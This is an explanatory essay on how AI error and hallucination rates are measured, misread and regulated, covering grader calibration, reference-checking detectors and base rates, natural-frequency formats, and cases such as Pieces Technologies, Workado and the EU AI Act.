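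A grader's accuracy can vary between models, so calibrating it once and applying the same correction to every model can distort comparisons. Suppose two models both have a true error rate of 2%, but the second writes denser sentences, which lower the grader's specificity from 95% to 93%. The measured rates are 6.7% and 8.7%. Correcting both with a specificity of 95% gives 2% and 4.3%, so the second model appears to make about twice as many errors.

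Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which the shared correction increased the error. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

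Calibrating separately for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. Another method, PPI++, starts from the accuracy in the hand-checked sample and uses the grader only to refine it. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model and making weaker claims if they are low or differ between models.

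A grader's accuracy can also vary within a single response. Niwa and colleagues had six models fact-check claims from answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. About a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and all six models judged these less accurately than the supplementary claims. An average sensitivity or specificity therefore overstates a grader's accuracy on the claims that readers care about most.

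### An audit of 606 flagged claims

Somebody has to check a grader's flags by hand to find out how often they are right. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked every flag from a test of 160 questions about European heart-disease guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, the verifier, split the answers into claims and compared the claims about the guidelines with passages retrieved from the guidelines. The researchers ran the test three times with each of four retrieval methods. Across all the runs, the verifier flagged 606 claim instances, which the researchers grouped into 160 distinct claims (coincidentally the same as the number of questions).

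| Result of the audit | Flagged instances | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 284 (47%) | 59 (37%) |
| Verifier's mistake | 235 (39%) | 75 (47%) |
| Correct according to another source | 50 (8%) | 18 (11%) |
| Follows another version of the guideline | 37 (6%) | 8 (5%) |
| Total | 606 | 160 |

The verifier's positive predictive value was 47% per instance but 37% per distinct claim, because it flagged each true error about five times on average and each correct claim it misjudged about three times. The 606 instances also provide much less evidence than 606 separate claims would. But the repetition is informative, because claims flagged under all four retrieval methods were true errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for those flagged under only one.

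The audit of flags can't reveal what the verifier missed, so a doctor also reviewed 100 claims that it had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. The researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. That is about 450 errors among 14,274 accepted claims, more than the 284 that the verifier caught.

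If we treat the flagged and accepted claims as the whole set, these figures give the verifier a sensitivity of roughly 39% and a specificity of roughly 98%. The measured error rate would be 4.1% and the true rate about 4.9%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 8.4%. Masimov and colleagues warn that trusting the verifier would overstate the number of detected errors about twofold. They are right, but the measured error rate would probably still be slightly too low, because the verifier's misses outnumbered its false alarms.

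False alarms introduced errors in this system because GPT-5.4 rewrote whatever the verifier flagged. Of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier misjudged, 15 became errors as a result. The study reports that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this counts only errors the verifier was still flagging at the end. With about seven accepted claims per answer and 3.2% of them wrong, the verifier would also have missed roughly one error for every four answers.

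A second check can remove most false alarms. Miyai and colleagues used one on their rebuilt research papers, then examined 97 of the remaining major contradictions by hand and found that 96% were real. They did not measure how many errors the grader missed, because that would have taken too much work. They argue that this precision is a reliable enough basis for comparing models, but that is true only if the grader misses a similar share of each model's errors.

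### Error detectors for users

The same arithmetic applies to tools that warn users about possible errors. Some scientific conferences now use them to look for invented references in submitted papers. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested a range of reference checkers, including general-purpose language models. In their main test set, 54% of references were false, but they consider 2% realistic for a conference. Applying their detection and false-alarm rates to 10,000 references gives the following:

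| Detector | Share false | False references flagged | Real references flagged | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 2,580 of 5,420 | 229 of 4,580 | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 95 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 16% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 4,911 of 5,420 | 705 of 4,580 | 87% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2% | 181 of 200 | 1,509 of 9,800 | 11% | 99.8% |
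| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 4,537 of 5,420 | 1,882 of 4,580 | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 167 of 200 | 4,028 of 9,800 | 4% | 99.4% |

A vendor could truthfully say that 92% of Gemini's flags were correct in testing, even though about five out of six would be wrong at a conference. Someone reviewing GPT-5.1's flags would have to look up 4,195 references to find 167 false ones. Kim and colleagues point out that every flag is an accusation against a named author and recommend that a person review each one.

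Gemini's flags are the most likely to be right, but it misses more than half of the false references. Claude catches nearly twice as many as Gemini does but raises about 1,000 more false alarms. A conference with few reviewers might prefer Gemini, while an author checking one bibliography before submission would probably prefer Claude.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) reports the same drop in financial data. Their detector searched market prices for signs of economic announcements. Its detections were 100% correct on a set of dates that all had announcements, 91% where 82% of dates had one, and 18% where about 10% did. Anyone who averaged the first two results would have expected 95.5% on the third set. The first set could not have revealed false alarms because every date in it had an announcement.

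Some measures of a detector's accuracy don't depend on prevalence. One is the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random correct one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a competition to detect errors in Arabic answers, the best systems scored about 0.77. The rules allowed only fairly small models without web search, and some questions came from a set chosen for consistently triggering errors. A detector with that score might have a sensitivity and specificity of about 70% each. If 2% of responses were false, fewer than 5% of the responses it flagged would actually be false.

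Even the false-alarm rate may change after testing. In the HALLMARK tests, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% on newer papers because it tended to flag references it didn't recognize. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7% in May to 15% in September under the same model name. Changing only the wording of the prompt shifted a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

When 2% of references are false, the negative predictive values are high mostly because false references are rare. Even without a detector, a reference has a 98% chance of being real. If Gemini clears it, that chance rises to 98.9%, so the risk that it is false falls from 2% to 1.1%. This is some reassurance about one reference, but it doesn't mean that Gemini catches most false ones. The reassurance also doesn't extend to a much less reliable source. When 54% of references are false, 39% of those that Gemini clears are false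 too.

Gemini's check also gives less reassurance about a whole document. If a paper has 20 references and Gemini clears them all, the chance that at least one is false is still about 20%, assuming errors are independent. Without the check, the chance would be 33%.

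## How readers misread error rates, and which formats help

Readers can form a false belief from an accurate error rate. Psychologists have studied some of the common misreadings since the 1970s, mostly by asking people about medical tests.

### Reversing a conditional probability

In a study published in 1982, David Eddy asked American physicians how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive screening mammogram. He told them that 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and that the mammogram flags 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) reports that 95 of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%, when the correct answer is 7.8%.

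Many of the physicians probably mistook the test's 80% sensitivity, the share of women with cancer who test positive, for the share of women with positive tests who have cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage saw students make the same mistake. When the problems gave percentages like Eddy's, 67 of 433 answers repeated the test's sensitivity, almost as many as the 69 that were right.

In the HALLMARK tests of reference checkers, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 91% of false references. A conference chair could misread this as a 91% chance that a flagged reference is false. If 2% of all references are false, that chance is 11%. Readers can also overlook the denominator. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% is a share of the questions it missed, but readers may think it means the model is wrong 86% of the time.

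### Ignoring the base rate

Some readers understand that the question asks for the chance of disease given a positive test, but leave out the prevalence. In 30 of the 433 answers, students subtracted the false-alarm rate from the sensitivity, which gives the same result whether the disease is rare or common. With Eddy's figures, subtraction gives 80% − 9.6% = 70.4%, so this mistake could also explain the physicians' estimates.

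Suppose a chatbot displays a warning on 80% of its wrong answers and 9.6% of its right ones. A lawyer first asks it obscure questions, gets wrong answers to 30% of them, and finds that 78% of the warnings are justified. The lawyer then moves on to easy questions, where only 1% of the answers are wrong, and trusts the warnings as much as before. Fewer than 8% of the warnings are now justified, although the warning system is the same.

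### Relative reductions without a baseline

A *relative reduction* is the fall in a rate divided by its starting value. An *absolute reduction* is the fall itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the May announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance. That could describe a fall from 20% of claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%:

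| Claim-level error rate | False claims per 1,000 | Absolute reduction per 1,000 | Responses of 20 claims with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 9.5% | 200 → 95 | 105 | 99% → 86% |
| 2% → 0.95% | 20 → 9.5 | 10.5 | 33% → 17% |

The last column assumes errors are independent. In the first case, a lawyer who asks for 20-claim memos will still find an error in most of them. In the second case, most memos were already free of errors, and the share with an error has halved.

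OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant gives a 52.5% reduction in errors but not the starting rate. OpenAI charts the rates per claim and per response in the model's system card, but people can easily repeat the percentage without them. Duke University's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), for example, gives the 52.5% with no baseline and says only that the prompts came from "technical domains", although OpenAI had chosen difficult ones. The size of a reduction also depends on the unit, since gpt-5-main's error rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's when counted per claim and 44% lower when counted per response.

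A consultancy's blog post, *Reading OpenAI's '52% Fewer Hallucinations' Claim*, warns companies not to treat the number as permission to use the model more widely. If the reduction held for its own prompts, a company that doubled its use would get about 5% fewer false claims than before. On conversations that users had flagged for errors, OpenAI's reduction was only 37.3%, and with that reduction, doubling the use would produce 25% more false claims.

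An error rate can also fall when the number of errors doesn't, because the denominator has grown. In a 2007 campaign advertisement, the former New York mayor Rudy Giuliani compared an 82% chance of surviving prostate cancer in the United States with 44% in England, although death rates from the disease were almost the same in the two countries. *Knowing Your Chances*, by Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, shows how screening can produce such a gap. If 440 of 1,000 men with progressive cancer are alive after five years, the survival rate is 44%. If screening also finds 2,000 harmless cancers, 2,440 of 3,000 men survive, or 81%, although nobody lives longer.

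Padding can lower a model's claim-level error rate in the same way, but it probably explains little of OpenAI's 52.5%. On OpenAI's health tests, GPT-5.5 Instant's responses were 6% to 21% longer than its predecessor's. Making 20% more claims with the same number of errors would lower the rate by only 17%.

Relative changes can alarm people as easily as they impress them. In October 1995, a British drug-safety committee warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The increase was from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to an estimated 13,000 extra abortions the following year.

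The format affects doctors too. In an experiment that Gigerenzer and colleagues cite, 91% of Danish general practitioners would have recommended a drug when shown its relative benefit, and 63% when shown its absolute benefit. Mixing the two formats misleads readers even more. A leaflet on hormone replacement therapy gave the benefit in relative terms, as up to 50% less colorectal cancer, and the harm in absolute terms, as 0.6% more breast cancer. The treatment prevented fewer than 6 colorectal cancers per 1,000 women and caused 6 breast cancers, but 60 of 80 women concluded that it prevented more cancers than it caused. A developer would invite the same mistake by announcing "50% fewer errors" in medicine alongside "0.6% more" in law.

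Relative reductions can make it easier to compare methods tested on prompts of different difficulty, where the absolute reductions would differ even if the methods were equally good. But readers can calculate the relative reduction from the two error rates, and not the other way around.

### Treating a count as a rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists court decisions about filings containing material made up by AI, typically citations of cases that don't exist. By November 23, 2026, it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

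The total of 2,334 cases does not show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because the database does not track all uses of AI in court filings. If people had filed a million documents written with AI, 2,334 cases would be about 1 in 430. If they had filed 100 million, it would be about 1 in 43,000. The count also leaves out inventions that no court noticed. It does prove that the problem exists and gives a rough minimum for its size.

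Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the database. Its growth from 149 to 690 cases in about six months of 2025 prompted eDiscovery Today's headline *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The article considers whether people had merely become better at finding cases, but asks why they then hadn't found many from earlier years. That is a fair reply, but it ignores the growing number of people using AI. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", which also relies on an unstated denominator, presumably the very large number of court filings.

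The count began to fall in 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. He may well be right, but we can't tell from the count alone. It fell by 19% from the first quarter to the third, which means the rate fell by 46% if the number of AI-assisted filings rose by half over the same period, but rose by 9% if that number fell by a quarter. A rise in filings seems much more likely than a fall. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

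The recent counts are probably incomplete as well. The database grew by 879 cases between May 17 and November 23, but only about 700 are dated to that period in the quarterly figures. The other 175 or so seem to be older cases that Charlotin added late, and he will presumably add more for the latest quarters.

A group's share of recorded errors doesn't show its error rate unless readers also know how much work the group produced. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64% of the entries in a British collection as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers, but warns that these figures "do not establish comparative rates of error". If people representing themselves had made 90% of the AI-assisted filings and lawyers 10%, the lawyers' rate would be about two and a half times as high.

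Some legal error rates do have a denominator. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialized legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those rates describe output that no lawyer had checked, while the database records errors that the filer missed and a court caught. To convert one figure into the other, you would need to know how often filers and courts catch mistakes.

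### Treating zero errors as zero risk

Suppose a hospital asks a chatbot 300 questions and finds no errors. A chatbot that gets 1% of such questions wrong would have a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of passing this test. If the hospital then asked that chatbot 10,000 questions a year, it would get about 100 wrong answers.

To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after *n* responses without an error, statisticians usually look for the rate *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

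(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a model makes no errors in *n* responses, the *rule of three* puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate at about 3/*n*. That limit is about 10% after 30 clean responses, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. The true rate may be far lower. A single error in 300 responses raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

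The rule assumes that the tested prompts resemble those in real use, that errors are independent and that the grader misses nothing. If the grader catches only half of all errors, 300 clean verdicts are compatible with a true rate of 2%. If the 300 claims come from 15 responses, and errors within a response have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 100 independent claims, and the limit rises to 2.9%. If the grader misses every error, the limit is meaningless. The food-ordering agent's automated gate passed all 100 test conversations despite their defects, and the rule would have given a limit of 3%.

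Even specialists can mistake a very small risk for none. Gigerenzer's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care* reports that most of the AIDS counselors tested took a positive HIV test as certain proof of infection. The test wrongly flags only about 1 in 10,000 uninfected men. But among men at low risk, only about 1 in 10,000 is infected, so about half of the positive results in this group are false.

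### Natural frequencies

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky concluded from such mistakes that people do not reason by Bayes' rule at all. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that the experiments had made the task needlessly hard by stating it in percentages. They proposed *natural frequencies*, which are counts from one stated group. Eddy's problem then becomes:

- Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of these 10 test positive.
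- Of the 990 women without breast cancer, 95 also test positive.
- How many of the women who test positive have breast cancer?

The answer is 8 of 103. With counts, Bayes' rule takes only an addition and a division, and the reader doesn't need to look up the base rate because the counts already reflect it. This is true only if the counts come from the same group. If the report said that the test flags 80 of 100 women with cancer and about 10 of 100 without, readers couldn't tell that there are 99 times as many women without cancer.

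Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested the idea on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student solved 15 problems twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with natural frequencies. Half of the versions gave the usual three figures, and the others gave only two, such as the share of women who test positive and the share who both test positive and have cancer. An answer counted as correct only if the result was right and the student's notes showed a valid method.

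| | Three figures | Two figures |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% correct | 28% correct |
| Natural frequencies | 46% correct | 50% correct |

In problems that gave three figures, natural frequencies reduced two kinds of error. Answers that merely repeated the sensitivity fell from 67 to 36, and answers that subtracted the false-alarm rate fell from 30 to 4.

Natural frequencies also helped doctors. *Simple tools for understanding risks* describes an experiment with 48 doctors who had 14 years of experience on average. Half saw a mammography problem stated in probabilities, and their answers ranged from 1% to 90%, with very few near the correct 8%. Most of those who saw natural frequencies were right or close. In a British study of a prenatal test for Down syndrome, 1 of 21 obstetricians given percentages found the correct probability, compared with 13 of 20 given natural frequencies.

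The best-known result comes from a 2007 training course in which Gigerenzer gave 160 gynecologists a mammography problem with a prevalence of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. They had to choose the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer from four options: 81%, 9 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1%. Only 21% chose the correct answer, 1 in 10, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from guessing. Another 60% chose either 9 in 10, which is the sensitivity, or 81%, which is the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Gigerenzer reports that 87% understood the answer after a one-hour lecture on converting percentages into natural frequencies. Because this compares one group before and after a lecture, we can't tell how much of the large improvement came from the format rather than from an hour's teaching, or how much the doctors remembered a year later.

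### Why natural frequencies help less than first reported

Later research found a smaller benefit. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, tried to reconcile twenty years of studies. In the version they published in 2017, people solved 24% of problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, according to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. The success rate was six times as high with natural frequencies, a gain of 20 percentage points, but people still got about three-quarters of the problems wrong.

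Weber and colleagues looked for the reason by asking 180 university students, most of them future mathematics teachers, to write down their calculations for two problems, one in natural frequencies and one in probabilities. On the natural-frequency problem, 49% of students converted the numbers to probabilities, perhaps because school had taught them to see probabilities as proper mathematics. Only 18% converted probabilities to natural frequencies on the other problem.

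On a problem about heroin addiction, students who calculated with natural frequencies were right more than half of the time, whichever format they were given, compared with 13% or less for those who calculated with probabilities. Some of this gap may reflect ability, because the students chose their own method. Natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 22% to 51% on the heroin problem, but only from 19% to 22% on one about drunk drivers.

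Natural frequencies may also be least helpful to readers who struggle with numbers. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave similar problems to 342 college students and found that the format mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

Reviews of natural frequencies can appear to contradict each other because researchers define the term differently. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) cites a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical research, which concluded that both health professionals and consumers understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. Another article from the same year found that natural frequencies were "not the best format" for describing a treatment's benefits and harms. Gigerenzer attributes the disagreement to definitions, because the second article used simple counts, such as the number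 of patients on a drug who got diarrhea, and a single count leaves no calculation for the format to simplify.

"9 of 1,000 responses contain an error" is a simple count. It tells the reader what the denominator is, which "0.9%" does not, but it is no easier to calculate with. Counts should help more when readers have to combine several figures. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a warning appears on 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. In natural frequencies, 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 16 of those carry a warning, as do 49 of the 980 right answers. These counts show that 16 of 65 warnings are justified and that 4 wrong answers have no warning.

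### One denominator for every comparison

Counts are easy to misread when the denominator changes. A risk of 1 in 25 is smaller than one of 1 in 20, but a reader who compares 25 with 20 may think it is larger. In the 2026 election test, the error rates were one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT, so the denominator rises as the error rate falls. Reporting them as 33, 25 and 10 of every 100 answers gives the higher error rate the larger number.

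Large numbers can also make the same risk feel bigger. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes an experiment in which people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 2,414 people out of 10,000 than when they read 24.14 out of 100. In another, most people hoping to draw a red ball picked a bag with 8 red and 92 white balls over one with better odds, presumably because they noticed the 8. Psychologists call this *ratio bias*, and the association advises using one denominator for all comparisons. A table that gives one model's errors per 100 responses and another's per 10,000 could make the first look more accurate even if the rates were identical.

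These experiments used diseases, drivers and colored balls, so their results may not carry over fully to AI error rates. A medical problem in a psychology experiment also gives every figure needed to solve it, while an AI announcement often gives only one. Changing the format can't supply the missing figures, but it makes their absence obvious. To restate "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" in counts, a writer has to fill in both blanks in "Of 1,000 claims, __ were false before and __ are false now."

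## What regulators have required of accuracy claims

Regulators have rarely told AI developers how to count errors. Most of their rules let a company choose its own accuracy figure but require it to have evidence for the figure or explain the calculation. The clearest examples so far are two American settlements, each over an impressive figure in an advertisement.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company their patients' data in real time. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". In September 2024 Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement over this and similar figures. His office called the metrics "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might have misled hospitals about how accurate and safe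 the products were (Texas Attorney General, 2024).

The announcement does not include a competing error rate or explain what was wrong with the company's rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told The HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces also complained that the press release misrepresented an agreement that never mentions the safety of the company's products. Neither the announcement nor the company's reply contains test results, so an outsider can't tell whether the advertised rate was false.

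The settlement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance" that lasts five years. It carries no financial penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If Pieces uses an accuracy metric in its marketing, it must disclose how it defines and calculates the metric. It must also warn current and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products. The company can still decide which errors count as severe and how many severe errors are acceptable.

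Pieces pointed out that the industry has no common standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. That reasonably explains why the company invented its own categories, but it is also the best argument for making the company disclose them, because a hospital can't look up what "severe" means if only the vendor has a definition.

### Per 100,000 what?

The attorney general's announcement quotes "<1 per 100,000" without a unit. The figure probably refers to summaries, judging by a press release from the previous year. In that release, Pieces Technologies (2023) reported its first million summaries, written for more than 72,000 patients. It put the severe hallucination rate below 0.1% and said it was on track for less than one error in a million "summaries generated". A hospital reading the advertisement could still reasonably have thought the unit was patients or individual claims.

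By September 2024 Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. The table shows what a rate of exactly 1 per 100,000 would mean for those summaries under each reading. It assumes 20 claims per summary and, as in the first million, about 14 summaries per patient.

| Unit | Number of units | Result at 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | about 390,000 | 4 patients with a severe error |
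| Summaries | 5.4 million | 54 summaries with a severe error |
| Claims | 108 million | 1,080 severely wrong claims |

The highest count is about 270 times the lowest, although the advertised rate is the same in every row.

The company's other figures are also hard to interpret. According to Healthcare Dive, the settlement also mentions a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same limit as the other category's 1 in 100,000, written in a different format. The 2023 press release gave its rate as "<.001" in one place and "less than 0.1%" in another. These are equal, but a reader who adds a percent sign to ".001" will think the rate is a hundred times lower.

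D Magazine reported that just 0.1% of the summaries had errors, but the company's claim covered only severe errors. Pieces compared its rate with studies that found serious factual errors in as many as 10% of patients' medical records. But a hospital patient's information can run to thousands of pages, so a whole record has many more chances to contain an error than a much shorter summary.

### The evidence such a rate would need

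Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations to support a rate below 1 per 100,000. This figure comes from the rule of three, which gives the highest error rate still plausible after a run of error-free cases. The table also includes the time doctors would need, assuming each summary takes five minutes to check against the patient's record.

| Claimed rate | Error-free summaries needed | Doctors' time |
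|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (2023 press release) | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 (advertised rate) | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (the company's goal) | 3,000,000 | 250,000 hours |

Twenty-five thousand hours is about 12 years of full-time work for one doctor. If the doctors found one severe error, they would need to review about 474,000 summaries in total to support the same claim.

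Pieces described a procedure that needs less physician review to Healthcare Dive. Its system picks summaries at random, and a second AI compares them with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries and corrects them. This review removes most false alarms. But nobody reads the summaries that the second AI doesn't flag, so any errors it misses count as correct text. If the second AI catches half of all severe hallucinations, the company needs 600,000 clean results instead of 300,000.

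A practical way to test the second AI's sensitivity is to plant known errors in real summaries and count how many it flags. If it flagged all of 100 planted errors, its sensitivity would probably be at least 97% for errors of that kind, though real ones might be harder to spot. Having doctors read a sample of unflagged summaries would be less practical and would not reveal much, because at an error rate near 1 in 100,000, they could read thousands without finding an error.

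None of this proves the advertised rate was wrong. Pieces had produced enough summaries to test the rate, and it gave the attorney general's office extensive documentation of its metrics and calculations, according to a company spokesperson. A hospital would have needed that same documentation to judge the rate.

### Workado's 98 percent

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. It brought a case against Workado, which advertised 98.3% accuracy for a tool that guesses whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The tool is an error-prone classifier rather than a chatbot, but the case is the FTC's most detailed treatment of a company applying a test result to the wrong material.

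According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build or test the model behind its detector. Students in Norway had trained it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' own tests on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. On a mix of non-academic human and AI text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

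The 98.3% was a real result, but Workado ignored the spectrum effect and wrongly presented the figure as the accuracy on its customers' texts.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it mistook the detector's sensitivity to AI-written text (53.2%) for its accuracy (74.5%). It said that the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content was just 53 percent", and a senior official said that the product did "no better than a coin toss".

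The difference matters to anyone whose writing goes through the detector. If half the texts in that test were AI-written, like half the training data, then a sensitivity of 53.2% and an accuracy of 74.5% imply a specificity of 95.8%. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200:

| | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 106 of 200 | 34 of 800 | 76% |
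| Coin toss | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 20% |

The detector misses almost as many AI essays as a coin flip would, but it wrongly flags far fewer innocent students. About one in four of the students it flags is innocent, so it is still a poor basis for discipline. Workado's accuracy claim was also badly wrong.

### What Workado has to keep on file

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, final since August 2025, lets Workado make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts. The order runs for 20 years.

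Its record-keeping rules come closer to the questions that matter for an error rate. For any test it relies on, Workado must keep:

- the reasons for its choice of metrics;
- the test data, with their sources and the share of each class;
- an explanation of why those data suit the product's expected uses;
- records of how it kept training data out of the test;
- the statistical analysis, including *confusion matrices*, which are two-by-two tables like those for medical tests.

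The company must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, including customer complaints. With these records, an FTC lawyer could recalculate the sensitivity and specificity and see whether the company had tested only academic text.

The order does not require Workado to publish the records, so customers can't do the same. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post an online statement about the evidence for a claim within a day of making it. The final order has no such provision, though one of its definitions still refers to the provision by title. Two advocacy groups asked for independent testing, and one of them also wanted Workado to say on its website how well its tools work. The FTC declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence were enough.

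The same law covers a chatbot developer's advertisements, but it doesn't require anyone to advertise an error rate, so a company that publishes none has no figure to defend. A company that publishes a relative reduction backed by good tests may also be within the law, even if readers can't tell what the starting rate was, as long as the claim doesn't mislead them in some other way.

The FTC has kept this approach under the Trump administration. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes a "dual approach" in which the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false claims about those products. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) also proposed a policy statement on accuracy, with comments due by the end of that month. It concerns companies that secretly steer their models' answers toward ideological aims, contrary to what consumers reasonably expect.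 Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that this differs from the agency's earlier focus on deceptive claims about capabilities. The proposal has little bearing on how to measure factual errors, because a model can make many of them without anyone steering it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than either settlement because it requires some companies to state an accuracy level even if they don't advertise one. The duty applies to *high-risk* systems, which include AI for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it a medical question.

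Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the accuracy level that the provider tested and that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Article 10 requires test data to be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A provider in Workado's position could hardly have met that requirement by testing on research abstracts.

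However, the Act doesn't name a unit. Suppose a company sells software that summarizes job applications in 20 claims each, and 1% of the claims are false. If errors are independent, 82% of the summaries contain no false claims. The company could declare an accuracy of 99% per claim or 82% per summary, and either would be an accuracy level with a metric. An employer comparing the software with a rival product would have to check whether both figures use the same unit.

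Technical standards could narrow that choice. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, and they missed the original 2025 deadline. The standard on accuracy and robustness was still a draft at the end of 2025. Companies won't have to follow the finished standards, but those that do will be legally presumed to comply.

The delay contributed to postponing the duties themselves. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

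### Diagnostic tests and generative devices

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2007 guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests recommends giving sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, for patients like those who will take the test. Both rates require a *reference standard*, the best available method for determining who has the condition. If a manufacturer can only compare its test with another imperfect one, the FDA recommends calling the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", so that nobody mistakes agreement for accuracy. A developer that checks one language model against another could adopt the same wording.

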